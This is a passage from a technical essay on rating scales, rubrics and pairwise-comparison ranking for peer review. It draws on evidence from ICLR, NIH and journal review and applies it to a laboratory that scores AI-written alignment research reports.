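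The ties would cause selection errors even if reviewers never made a mistake. In that case levels 3 and 4 would hold the best 24% of papers, and the conference would have to pick the other 8% at random from the 57% at level 2, where only about one paper in seven belongs in the top 32%. It would then select 77.5% of the papers in the top 32%.

Arbuzov and colleagues rebuilt the 2026 conference and altered one thing at a time to separate the effect of the scale from the effects of other changes between 2026 and 2027.

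| Reviewer error | Levels | Reviews per paper | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3.9 | 63.8% |
| 2027 | 6 | 3.9 | 63.1% |
| 2027 | 4 | 3.9 | 60.9% |
| 2027 | 6 | 3.1 | 60.0% |
| 2027 | 4 | 3.1 | 58.4% |

The four-level scale lowered the result by 2.2 percentage points with 2026's number of reviews and by 1.6 with 2027's. Having fewer reviews lowered it somewhat more, by 2.5 to 3.1 points. Replacing the average with the model's best estimate of each paper's quality raised the result only from 58.5% to 58.7%, because the information was already lost when the reviewers entered their ratings.

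The caveats about the simulated reruns apply to these figures too. Random tie-breaking matters most, because ICLR's area chairs can use the reviews and the authors' replies to choose among tied papers. ICLR will not make its final 2027 decisions until 16 December 2026, and more reviews may have arrived since the early November snapshot. The loss from the scale also depends on where reviewers placed the cutoffs between levels, so another four-level form might do better or worse.

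Other evidence on coarse scales supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. ICLR used four levels once before, in 2020, also with about three reviews per paper. Nearly a quarter of that year's papers got identical scores from all their reviewers, and reviewers agreed less than in 2017, 2018 or 2019. Huang tested the scale separately by merging the ten-point scores of 2021 into four levels. The reliability of a single review fell only from 0.376 to 0.345, a difference that Huang could not distinguish from zero, but 47.2% of papers were tied at the threshold if each had two reviewers. So a coarse scale can make decisions at the threshold worse even when it barely changes overall reliability.

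The small losses that Visscher and Yengo find are consistent with this. They measure how well scores follow quality over the whole range of reports, while a conference depends heavily on the part of the range near its acceptance cutoff. Four levels is also fewer than the five at which they find the loss becomes small.

### Grant scoring at NIH

In 2009 NIH replaced its 41-level rating scale with a nine-level one. Reviewers had scored applications from 1.0, the best, to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. NIH's *Scoring System and Procedure* (2009) explains that even experienced reviewers could not reliably make such fine distinctions, and that ratings had grown more positive over time and filled only part of the range. NIH described each level of the new scale and told reviewers to spread their scores across all nine, with few 1s and few 9s. It had first planned seven levels, although measurement experts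 had earlier recommended eight to eleven.

NIH expected more ties. It regarded a tie as a sign that reviewers could not reliably separate two applications on scientific merit, so the choice between them should rest on other considerations, such as the balance of its portfolio. This is reasonable if reviewers see no difference, but a tie can also mean that the scale was too coarse to record a difference they did see.

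NIH's *Evaluation Summary of New 1-9 Scoring System* (2009) reports that all 22 reviewers who answered a survey after two trial meetings were at least somewhat satisfied with the new scale. A few wanted to know how rarely they should give a top score. One complained that reviewers were told to score applications relative to each other, while the descriptions of the scores were absolute. The two contradict each other, because if every application in a batch is excellent, a reviewer cannot both follow the descriptions and spread the scores.

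By 2016, scores were compressed again despite descriptions and an instruction to spread them. According to NIH's *A Pilot Study of Half-Point Increments in Scoring*, many applications had final scores (the panel's average multiplied by ten) between 20 and 40 on a range from 10 to 90. Many were tied at exactly 20 or 30, and in the worst-affected panels competitive applications got almost nothing but 1s and 2s. Without a comparison on common terms, it is hard to say whether the old scale would have been worse.

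NIH then tested a finer scale. In 39 panels, reviewers gave 1,371 applications their official whole-number score and could add a second, unofficial score half a point higher or lower. *Testing of 2 Application Ranking Approaches at the National Institutes of Health* (Nakamura, Rubinstein and colleagues) reports that half points spread the scores and halved the number of ties, and that 72% of reviewers wanted to adopt them. But NIH's own write-up calls the effect minimal. New peaks formed near 25 and 35, and in every panel the two sets of scores ranked the applications almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Compression at a score of 20 fell in 49% of the panels, rose in 13% and stayed the same in the rest.

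The number of ties does not show whether half points improve the scores, because reviewers who added half points at random would also break ties. A laboratory would need to know whether the new distinctions are right, for example whether a second panel makes the same ones, and neither account examines this. The high correlation is not decisive either, because it covers all the discussed applications, and the order of the few at the top could still have changed. But the pilot gives no evidence that NIH's reviewers had finer opinions than they could express in whole numbers.

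### Percentiles and quotas

A percentile ranks a report against a reference group. NIH converts many of its scores into percentiles by ranking each application against those that the same panel scored in the current round and the two before it. This corrects for panels that score generously, but applications with tied scores still get the same percentile.

Reviewers can also give percentiles directly. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asks for a percentile and an interval that expresses the evaluator's uncertainty. An evaluator might put a paper at the 80th percentile and expect the right figure to lie between the 65th and the 90th. No one can use a hundred steps reliably, and the interval shows how imprecise the rating is. It also distinguishes a reviewer who is sure that a report is average from one who has no idea how good it is.

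Some evidence suggests that reviewers know when they are unsure. Arbuzov and colleagues calculated that at ICLR 2023 the ratings of two confident reviewers correlated at 0.27, and those of two less confident reviewers at 0.20. By 2025 the correlations were 0.20 and 0.16. Stated confidence therefore helps only a little, and agreement doesn't prove that the confident reviewers were right. Percentiles also need a named reference group. Otherwise one reviewer will compare a report with everything published in the field and another with the best papers they remember.

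A forced distribution fixes the share of reports at each level, for example by allowing each reviewer one top score for every ten reports. This prevents compression, but it works badly when reviewers read only a few reports each. Suppose a tenth of all reports deserve the top level and each reviewer reads four at random. About two reviewers in three will have no such report, and about one in twenty will have more than one. If every reviewer had to name one top report, most of the reports named would not deserve it. Applying the shares to the whole pool after combining the scores is safer, but it adds no information, and ties between reports with the same mean still have to be broken.

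NIH is considering a distribution of this kind. In its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), reviewers would still score from 1 to 9, but applicants and NIH funding staff would see only whether an application was in the top quarter ("most competitive"), in the second quarter ("competitive") or not discussed. NIH argues that scores are imperfect estimates and that funding decisions rely on them too much. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that the change would hide scores from the people who need them. It accepts that scores may not separate two applications with similar scores, but says they can still meaningfully distinguish the top of a group from the bottom.

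The society has the better statistical argument. An imprecise score still contains information, and reporting it with a margin of error would address NIH's worry without discarding that information. Broad categories are also still imprecise at their boundaries, where a small error can change whether an application is rated "most competitive".

### When the reports keep improving

The work that conferences and funders review is roughly similar from year to year. But a laboratory that trains an AI system on its reviewers' scores expects the system's reports to improve, so a scale that fits the first batch may soon have too little room at the top.

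Visscher and Yengo's formula can show how quickly this happens. This example uses their five-level scale, with divisions placed to suit the first batch. The average report improves from batch to batch, while the reviewers' standards and the spread of their opinions within each batch stay the same. Improvement is measured in standard deviations of the reviewers' opinions.

| Improvement since the first batch | Scores at the top level | Average score | Variation in opinion that the scores capture |
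|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.0 | 92% |
| 1 | 40% | 4.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 77% | 4.7 | 55% |
| 3 | 96% | 4.95 | 19% |

The reports improve by the same amount at each step, but the average score rises by 1.0, then 0.7, then about 0.25. The laboratory could easily conclude that training had stopped working. The scores also stop separating the reports within a batch, and a training reward depends on that separation. This adds to the fall in reliability that occurs when the weak reports disappear, because here the reviewers still see differences but can't record them.

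Extra levels at the top solve this problem, provided that reviewers can tell what belongs there. In the same calculation, two more levels of the same width would keep the captured variation above 90% after an improvement of two standard deviations. It is best to include them from the start, because a laboratory that changes its form halfway through training would lose its record of progress. When NIH changed its scale, it warned reviewers that old scores could not simply be converted into new ones.

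The new levels need descriptions that reviewers can apply to work that is better than anything in the first batch. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, has a separate certification for its best papers, described as those that a leading conference would probably choose for an oral or spotlight presentation. A laboratory could similarly define each upper level by a specific published paper that all its reviewers know, so that a 9 means as good as that paper. If reviewers scored a few of these papers again with every batch, the laboratory could also check whether the reviewers' standards had changed.

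Percentiles and forced distributions are poor at showing improvement between batches unless the reference group stays fixed. If the laboratory ranks each batch only against itself, the average report will always be at the 50th percentile, however good it is. With a fixed group, scores reach a ceiling again once nearly every report is better than nearly everything in the group.

Adding levels to a scale helps only if reviewers have finer distinctions to record. A longer scale would not have made the two NeurIPS 2021 committees agree on which papers deserved special presentation. It also would not correct for a reviewer who is harsh on everything, or for an error that all the reviewers share. For ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that continuous scores would have raised the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to only 61.7%.

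## Writing and using a scoring rubric

Reviewers who see the same faults in a report may still score it differently, because they disagree about how much each fault should count. A better scale won't resolve that disagreement, but a rubric lets the laboratory decide once, for all reports, how much each point matters.

### Choosing and wording the criteria

The criteria should come from the decisions that the scores will inform. A laboratory can ask its experts to compare a few old reports and write down why they preferred one to another. Reasons that keep coming up are good candidates for criteria. A criterion that would never change an expert's decision only takes up reviewing time. In a working group's interim report, NIH (2020) listed similar advice for its own forms: to organize the criteria around a few key questions and define each one conceptually.

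Each rubric item should be specific enough that two experts would check the same part of the report to answer it. For example, "Did the researchers compare the trained model with the same model before training?" is better than "Is the evaluation rigorous?", which leaves each expert to decide what rigor means.

An item should also cover only one thing. In August 2022 the publisher Elsevier added nine questions to the review forms of 220 journals, and Malički and Mehmani (2024), in *Structured peer review*, compared the answers of two reviewers on each of 107 manuscripts. Agreement was lowest, at 52%, on a question that asked whether statistical analyses, controls, sampling and statistical reporting were all "appropriate and well described". A reviewer who thought the analysis was correct but thinly described could reasonably answer either way. Statistics are also hard to judge, so the wording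 may explain only part of the disagreement. Another flaw, which Malički and Mehmani later fixed, was that "yes" meant the manuscript was fine on most questions but meant something needed work on three.

Reviewers often can't tell that an item is ambiguous. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* describes a 22-item manual for physicians in Germany who check medical experts' reports on whether people are able to work. After training, none of the 19 reviewers reported trouble understanding it, but in the reviews that followed, the reliability of the items ranged from 0.09 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Having several experts answer every item for the same reports shows which items are bad.

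Dropping every item with low agreement would be a mistake, though, because a laboratory could be left with a rubric that mainly assesses writing. Elsevier's reviewers agreed most (72%) on whether a manuscript's structure and flow needed improving, and almost least (53%) on whether the data supported the conclusions.

### Yes/no items and graded levels

A yes/no item works well for checking whether a report contains something. It works badly for matters of degree, such as how well the report dealt with other explanations, because experts who almost agree can give opposite answers. Items about matters of degree need at least three levels, each with a description.

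A single yes/no answer loses much of what the reviewer thinks, as the earlier comparison of scales showed. A rubric with several yes/no items can keep more of it, since ten items give eleven possible totals. The extra totals help only if the items measure different things, because ten versions of the same question would mostly produce totals of zero or ten.

The following draft rubric is for AI-written reports on alignment experiments. In the first item, "threat model" means an account of which failure the research is about and how it could cause harm. An example for the third item is a model that seems to be hiding its goals but has only misread its instructions. A "yes" earns the item's full weight and "partly" earns half. The last four columns show two possible sets of weights and the answers for two hypothetical reports.

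| Item | Answers | Weights favoring rigor | Weights favoring importance | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report state its threat model? | Yes/no | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Could the main experiment have refuted the main claim? | Yes/no | 20 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Did the experiments rule out simpler explanations? | Yes, all plausible ones / partly / no | 30 | 20 | Yes | Partly |
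| Do the conclusions stay within the models and settings tested? | Yes/no | 15 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Could another team repeat the main experiment from the report? | Yes/no | 15 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| If the claim is right, would it change what alignment researchers do? | Yes, substantially / partly / no | 10 | 50 | Partly | Yes |

Report X is a careful study of a modest question. Report Y studies a more important question, but it doesn't test one simpler explanation and draws conclusions about models that nobody tested. With the first weights, X gets 95 points and Y gets 70, but with the second, X gets 75 and Y gets 85.

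The ranking depends only on the three items where the answers differ. X ranks higher when the weight on simpler explanations, plus twice the weight on staying within the tests, exceeds the weight on importance. Equal weights would favor X, but equal weighting is also a choice. If all items have equal weight, splitting one criterion into two items doubles its influence, so a rubric with eight items on method and one on importance mostly measures method.

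### Combining the answers

A weighted total lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is sensible for most items but not all. For example, a clear threat model doesn't make up for a main experiment that could not have refuted the claim. The laboratory can make an item like this a requirement, so that a report that fails it cannot pass, whatever its total.

When a rubric sets requirements, the order in which the laboratory combines the reviewers' answers can change the verdict. Suppose three reviewers check three required items, and each fails the report on a different one. Each item then has two votes to pass. If the laboratory takes the majority on each item, the report meets all the requirements, although every reviewer would have rejected it. If it takes each reviewer's overall verdict first, the report fails unanimously. The first method is better if the lone objections are probably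 mistakes, and the second is better if each reviewer may have found a real fault that the others missed. With weighted totals, the order doesn't matter, because averaging the answers first gives the same result as averaging the totals.

### Training reviewers on sample reports

Before using the rubric, the experts should all apply it to the same few reports without discussing them, and compare their answers item by item. The reports should include weak and borderline ones, since almost any wording works on an excellent report. The experts should then rewrite the items they disagreed on and try the new version on different reports, because they will remember their answers to the first ones. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*, on the same German program, used a similar test to evaluate a three-day course. Every physician assessed three anonymized reports, so their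 answers could be compared directly.

The most encouraging trial of training is also the most artificial. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch either an 11-minute video about NIH's rating scale or no video. The professors then read four short descriptions of proposals, such as a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness, and were asked to give each the score that matched NIH's definitions.

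| | No video | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 35% | 74% |
| Reliability of one person's scores | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 95% confidence interval for reliability | 0.32–0.96 | 0.71–0.99 |

Experienced reviewers said they knew the scale better than novices did, but they were no more accurate, so the scale is worth teaching even to experts. However, nobody in the trial read a proposal. They were given descriptions that already included how serious the weaknesses were, which is much of what reviewers disagree about in real reviewing. Sattler and colleagues call their results a best case.

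Training has done less in more realistic settings. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports a randomized trial during real grant review, in which reviewers who got individual feedback agreed no more than those who got a general feedback report. Since both groups got some feedback, the trial can't show whether feedback is better than none. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers found more errors in manuscripts after completing a self-taught package, but the benefit did not seem to last. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training that found no clear evidence of an effective method. A practice session still takes little effort and exposes badly worded items, but organizers shouldn't expect it to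 make experts agree about quality.

### What structured forms do to agreement

The best baseline for journals is *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), a meta-analysis of 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of one review was 0.34. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.17 in the studies that reported it. Even these figures may be too high, because larger studies found lower reliability. The fitted trend falls from 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for one of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies are published mainly when they find high agreement. They compared types of rating scale but not structured forms with free-form reviews, so their analysis shows how much room there is for improvement but not whether a rubric would help.

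The Elsevier pilot comes closer to testing that. Its clearest benefit was coverage. Of the 214 reviewers, 92% answered every question, although they could skip any of them. About half also pasted in an ordinary review, probably written beforehand, and these reviews covered a median of only four of the nine topics. Just 16% of these reviews asked the authors to list specific limitations. When an ordinary review doesn't mention limitations, an editor can't know whether the reviewer was satisfied or never thought about them. A form with a question about limitations removes that doubt and lets the editor compare manuscripts on the same points.

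The evidence on agreement is weaker. The two reviewers made the same final recommendation for 41% of manuscripts, compared with 31% at the same journals from 2019 to 2021. With 107 manuscripts, the margin of error on the 41% is about nine percentage points either way, and Elsevier did not assign the form at random, so something else may have changed. Agreement on the separate questions ranged from 52% to 72%. Malički and Mehmani counted generously, treating reviewers who both approved of a section as agreeing even if they suggested different changes. But not all the other pairs disagreed, because some reviewers had skipped the question or called it not applicable.

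Grant panels have used separate criteria for longer, and their reviewers still disagree. Since 2019, three of the four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied have used the same three criteria: excellence, impact and implementation. A single review at these funders had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.26, although the data include some years before 2019. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured forms because most of the disagreement was specific to the application rather than a stable habit of the reviewer, but they expect only small gains.

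Partial structure, such as a list of guiding questions, may not help at all. *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* compared three kinds of journal review by how many of the published papers were later retracted. Retractions were more common after reviews with guiding questions than after reviews with a form or checklist or reviews with no guidance. The pattern differed by field, and journals choose their own procedures, so the guiding questions may not have caused the difference.

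### NIH's simplified framework

NIH changed the rubric for most of its research project grants in 2025. Reviewers had scored five criteria separately. The *Simplified Peer Review Framework* keeps all five but groups them into three factors.

| Factor | Earlier criteria | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Significance, innovation | Score from 1 (best) to 9 |
| Rigor and feasibility | Approach | Score from 1 to 9 |
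| Expertise and resources | Investigators, environment | Sufficient, or an explanation of the gaps |

Reviewers also give an overall impact score from 1 to 9. This is a separate judgment and not an average of the factors.

According to Reed (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, NIH made the change because reviewers had paid too much attention to methods and too little to whether the research was worth doing, they tended to avoid risk, and well-known investigators and institutions had an unfair advantage. Training slides from the University of Kentucky describe the last problem as "giving big names a pass". NIH could not drop the criteria on investigators and environment, because federal regulations require reviewers to consider them. Under the new form, a reviewer decides only whether the team can carry out this project, so a famous team can't earn a better score on this factor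 than an adequate one. But reviewers still know who the applicants are, and a famous name may still influence the other two factors and the overall score.

NIH also told reviewers for the first time how to weight its criteria. The score for importance now limits the overall score, so an unimportant project can't get a good overall score even if its methods are excellent.

Reed reports a regression on 31,432 cases from the first round, which shows how much the overall score changed when one factor changed by a point and the others stayed the same. An older analysis covers more than 123,000 applications from 2010 to 2013. It used final panel scores from 10 to 90, so the table shows its figures divided by ten to make them roughly comparable with Reed's.

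| | 2010–2013 | First round of the new framework |
|---|---|---|
| Significance and innovation | 0.34 + 0.14 = 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Approach | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Reed concludes that importance now carries more weight. It does relative to methods, but on this rough conversion that is because the weight on the approach fell, while the weight on importance hardly changed. The comparison also sets individual reviewers' scores in the new figures against panels' final scores in the old ones, and the table leaves out an interaction between approach and significance that the older analysis included. One of Reed's captions swaps the names of the first two factors, so 0.47 and 0.54 may need to be switched.

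These results show that reviewers changed their weights, as NIH had told them to, but not whether they now agree more or choose better research. Later rounds will be harder to interpret because panels discussed only about a third of applications after the government shutdown of late 2025, and NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended some of the emergency changes.

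### The halo effect

NIH's concern about famous names is an example of the halo effect, in which one overall impression affects the answers to every item. Length can also create such an impression. The padded reviews in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment got higher ratings because they were longer, and an AI-written report might likewise get credit for rigor because it is fluent.

The halo effect makes a rubric look more informative than it is. If the errors in *k* items have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging the items reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent items would:

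$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Ten items whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.6 independent items. A laboratory would learn more from a second reviewer than from another ten items.

The laboratory can look for the effect in its own data. Some correlation between items is expected, because careful experiments may really go with important questions. If that explains the correlation, one reviewer's answers about rigor should also predict another reviewer's answers about importance. If they predict only the same reviewer's answers, the correlation comes from how the reviewer judges the work, not from the work itself. The analyst should first subtract each reviewer's average on each item, because a lenient reviewer is generous on all of them.

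Several precautions may weaken the halo effect. Reviewers can answer one item for all the reports before moving to the next item, or the laboratory can give different items to different reviewers. It can also ask reviewers to cite the passage that supports each answer. Hiding the authors' names removes one source of the effect, though an AI-written report may not name any authors.

### Learning a common weighting

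Reviewers who agree on every item may still weight the items differently when they give an overall score, a problem researchers call commensuration bias. The organizers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, tried to prevent it with written rules for turning eight criterion scores into a recommendation. They wanted to accept exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers to strongly accept any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on some criterion and no 1 on any. A clearly written paper that was below average on every other criterion would have qualified. Many reviewers ignored the rules.

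Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. Each review contains a list of criterion scores, $x_{ia}$, and an overall score, $y_{ia}$, from reviewer *i* for paper *a*. The method looks for a single function *f* that turns criterion scores into overall scores with the smallest total error:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i \sum_a |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|$$

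The function can take any form, not just a weighted sum, as long as a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion doesn't get a lower overall score. The organizers then apply the function to each review's criterion scores and use the result in place of the reviewer's own overall score. A reviewer who cares unusually little about novelty still influences the result by judging how novel the paper is, but no longer by giving novelty less weight.

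Noothigattu and colleagues chose absolute errors to get three properties. If all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the function should return that score. If one paper's overall scores, sorted from highest to lowest, are at least as high as another's at every position, the first paper should not end up with a lower score than the second. No reviewer should be able to pull the result toward their own opinion by exaggerating. They proved that, within a broad family of error measures, only the sum of absolute errors gives all three properties.

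The reason is that minimizing absolute errors gives a median, while minimizing squared errors gives a mean. Suppose one reviewer thinks a paper deserves a 1 and another a 0. The mean is 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by reporting a 2. A median doesn't move when a reviewer whose score is already above it reports a higher one. The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores, which doesn't happen at a real conference.

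Noothigattu and colleagues tried the method on 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference, where reviewers rated five criteria and the paper overall from 1 to 10. Reviewers' own overall scores differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.47 points, so a common rule described most of them fairly well. Selecting the same number of papers by the learned scores would have kept 79.2% of the 649 accepted papers and replaced about 135. They believe the new selection is better because it reflects the whole community's view, but they had no outside measure of quality to test this. Some of the 135 may also have changed for other reasons, since a conference doesn't accept papers by a formula.

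Goldberg and colleagues used the same method on the ratings of reviews at NeurIPS 2022. On ratings not used to fit it, the common function's predictions differed from evaluators' overall scores by 0.46 points on average. Fitting a separate function for each type of evaluator did not reduce the error, so they found no sign that the types weighted the criteria differently.

A small laboratory will rarely have enough reviews to learn such a flexible function. It could instead fit a weighted sum or let its experts agree on the weights. A learned rule also preserves whatever preferences the reviewers share. For example, a rule learned from NIH's reviews from 2010 to 2013 would have reproduced the emphasis on methods that NIH later decided to reduce.

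### What overall judgment adds

An expert reading a report can notice things that the rubric's writer did not foresee. For example, a report could satisfy all six items in the draft above even if some of the test questions had leaked into the model's training data. Rubrics that a language model extracts from published papers, like those of Goel and colleagues, have the same limitation.

The value of one quality can also depend on another. An important question adds little to a study's value if the experiment can't answer it, but a weighted sum gives the same credit for importance either way. NIH tells reviewers that an application need not be strong in every category to have a major impact, which is one reason to ask for the overall score separately.

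Some disagreement is also useful. Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who think very high agreement may mean the reviewers are too similar. A specialist may see that a method can't work, while a generalist may see that the result wouldn't matter even if the method worked. If both have to answer the same narrow questions, they may agree more because neither can record what the other missed.

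The journal *mSphere* therefore planned to use both formats. Imperiale (2024), in *Structured reviews pilot in mSphere*, announced a form with specific questions about matters such as controls and citations, followed by an ordinary written review.

A laboratory can do the same by asking for an overall score and a short explanation after the rubric items. It can then compare each overall score with the weighted total. If one reviewer's overall scores regularly differ from the totals, that reviewer probably weights the items differently. If several reviewers score the same report far below its total, they have probably seen a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, and they should have described it in their explanations. When such a fault keeps appearing, the laboratory should add an item for it and have reviewers answer that item for some of the earlier reports, so that old and new totals remain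 comparable.

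## Comparing reports in pairs and ranking them

A rubric can specify which points matter, but reviewers still differ in how harshly they score. Pairwise comparisons avoid that problem, but the laboratory then has to combine many separate answers into one ranking, and preferably into quality estimates with margins of error.

### From preferences to estimates of quality

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the basic idea in 1927. People don't get exactly the same impression of a thing each time they look at it, so Thurstone treated an impression as the thing's quality plus a random error. A person comparing two things picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment. In the notation of the score model, reviewer *j* prefers report *i* to report *k* when

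$$q_i + b_j + e_{ij} > q_k + b_j + e_{kj}$$

The leniency terms cancel. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that *i* wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } k) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_i - q_k}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Two equally good reports each win half the time. A report that is better by one σ wins 84% of the time.

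The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, starts from odds instead. Each report has a positive strength *w*, and the odds that *i* beats *k* are $w_i$ to $w_k$, so a report of strength 3 beats a report of strength 1 three times out of four. Writing each strength as $w = e^{\theta}$ gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } k) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_k} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_k)}}$$

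Here θ is latent quality on a new scale, where a difference of 1.1 means odds of three to one. The curve is almost the same shape as Thurstone's. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the two models as special cases of a general one, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference in quality. Most people use Bradley–Terry because it is easier to compute.

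The usual way to estimate the qualities is to find the values that make the experts' answers most probable. If the answers are independent, their joint probability, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{\text{comparisons}} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{\text{winner}} - \theta_{\text{loser}})}}$$

Only differences in θ matter, so the analyst fixes the average at zero. At the maximum, each report's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

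### One upset, and none

Suppose two experts compare each pair among three reports, G, H and K, and nobody judges more than one pair. Both experts prefer G to H, and both prefer H to K. On G and K they split, so K gets one surprising win. The likelihood is

$$L = P(G \text{ beats } H)^2 \times P(H \text{ beats } K)^2 \times P(G \text{ beats } K) \times P(K \text{ beats } G)$$

H won two of its four comparisons, and by symmetry its quality is 0, with G at some value *a* and K at −*a*. G won three of its four, so *a* has to satisfy

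$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-a}} + \frac{2}{1+e^{-2a}} = 3$$

which gives *a* = 0.76. The fitted chance that G beats K is 82%, although they won one comparison each, because the comparisons with H also count as evidence. Six answers don't settle much, however. The difference between G and K is 1.5 with a standard error of 1.4, and the answers are only about twice as probable under these estimates as they would be if all three reports were equally good.

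The earlier example of six reports has the opposite problem. Each reviewer's order of four reports yields six comparisons, so the laboratory has 18 in all. C and E tie once, which counts as half a win for each. No report loses to a worse one, and A wins all six of its comparisons. A higher value for A always makes those six wins more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and the estimate for A diverges to infinity. The estimate for F, which always loses, diverges in the other direction. Dropping A and F wouldn't help, because C and E still win every comparison with B and D. The estimates are finite only if, however the reports are divided into two groups, neither group wins every comparison between them.

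One remedy is a prior, an assumption about which qualities are plausible before any comparisons are made. The analyst multiplies the likelihood by the prior and maximizes the product, so extreme estimates need strong support from the comparisons. In the table, the prior for each report is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Report | True quality, relative to the average | Estimate from the orderings | Raw mean score |
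|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.3 | 4 |
| D | −1.2 | −0.8 | 4 |
| F | −2.2 | −1.2 | 4 |

The pairwise rankings correct every mistake in the raw means. The distances between reports are less trustworthy, because a wider prior would have spread the same reports further apart.

More comparisons also solve the problem if they include upsets. Experts make errors, so upsets usually happen eventually, as K's win did among the three reports. But if one report is so much better than the rest that it never loses, no number of comparisons will show how much better it is. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst possible error has no limit unless the analyst assumes a bound on the qualities.

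### Which pairs to show

Comparing every pair among *n* reports once takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 15 for six reports, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand, so a laboratory with a large batch has to choose which pairs to compare.

The chosen pairs must link all the reports, directly or through other reports. If interpretability experts compare only interpretability reports, and other experts compare only reports on oversight, scores can't be compared across the two groups, because adding any constant to every score in one group would fit the results equally well. A single comparison between the groups still leaves the difference between them very uncertain. Suppose there are 20 reports of similar quality, ten in each of two areas, and experts compare every pair within each area but only one pair across areas, which makes 91 comparisons in all. The estimated difference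 between two typical reports from different areas then has a standard error of about 2.4, on a scale where a difference of 1.1 means odds of three to one that an expert prefers the higher-scoring report. Spreading the 91 comparisons at random over all 20 reports would cut the standard error to about 1.

In Shah and colleagues' theoretical bounds, the total squared error grows with the cube of the number of items when only one compared pair links two clusters of items. It grows only with the square when people compare all pairs, or when they use a well-mixed design that compares each item with just a few others. Random pairing usually produces such a design if each report appears about equally often.

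Random pairing wastes some effort on mismatched reports. A comparison that one report would win 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much information as an even one. Adaptive pairing therefore uses the results so far to match reports that seem close in quality. But a report with a few lucky early wins is then compared with other early winners, and rarely with the reports that would have lowered its score. As a result, luck exaggerates the differences between scores and makes them look more reliable than they are.

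The usual measure of reliability for comparisons, scale separation reliability, shows why:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of the estimates} - \text{mean squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimates}}$$

Anything that spreads the estimates raises the reliability coefficient, whether or not the spread is real. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive pairing with random judgements and got values above 0.8. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same inflation with real English essays. The adaptive study had a reported reliability of 0.97, but when judges compared all pairs in a subset of the essays, the figure was 0.82. A separate study with non-adaptive pairing reported only 0.70, yet its results agreed slightly better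 with the principal examiner's marks. A laboratory that wants the efficiency of adaptive pairing should also collect some random pairs and calculate reliability from those.

Experts also need to know from the form whether ties are allowed. The basic model does not include ties. Forcing a choice keeps the analysis simple and makes experts compare the reports more carefully, but an expert who sees no difference will answer at random. Counting a tie as half a win for each report, as in the example above, avoids these random answers. More elaborate versions of the model estimate how close two reports must be before experts call them equal. A tie option is worth having if experts use it sparingly, which the laboratory can check by counting each expert's ties.

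### How many comparisons are enough

The best evidence comes from education, where examiners use the method, called comparative judgment, to grade essays and other work. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison counts for two pieces, so a hundred reports would need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90, compared with 4,950 to cover every pair. The method reduces the number of comparisons less in smaller batches. With 20 reports, comparing every pair once puts each report in only 19 comparisons, so a reliability of 0.90 would require repeating some pairs.

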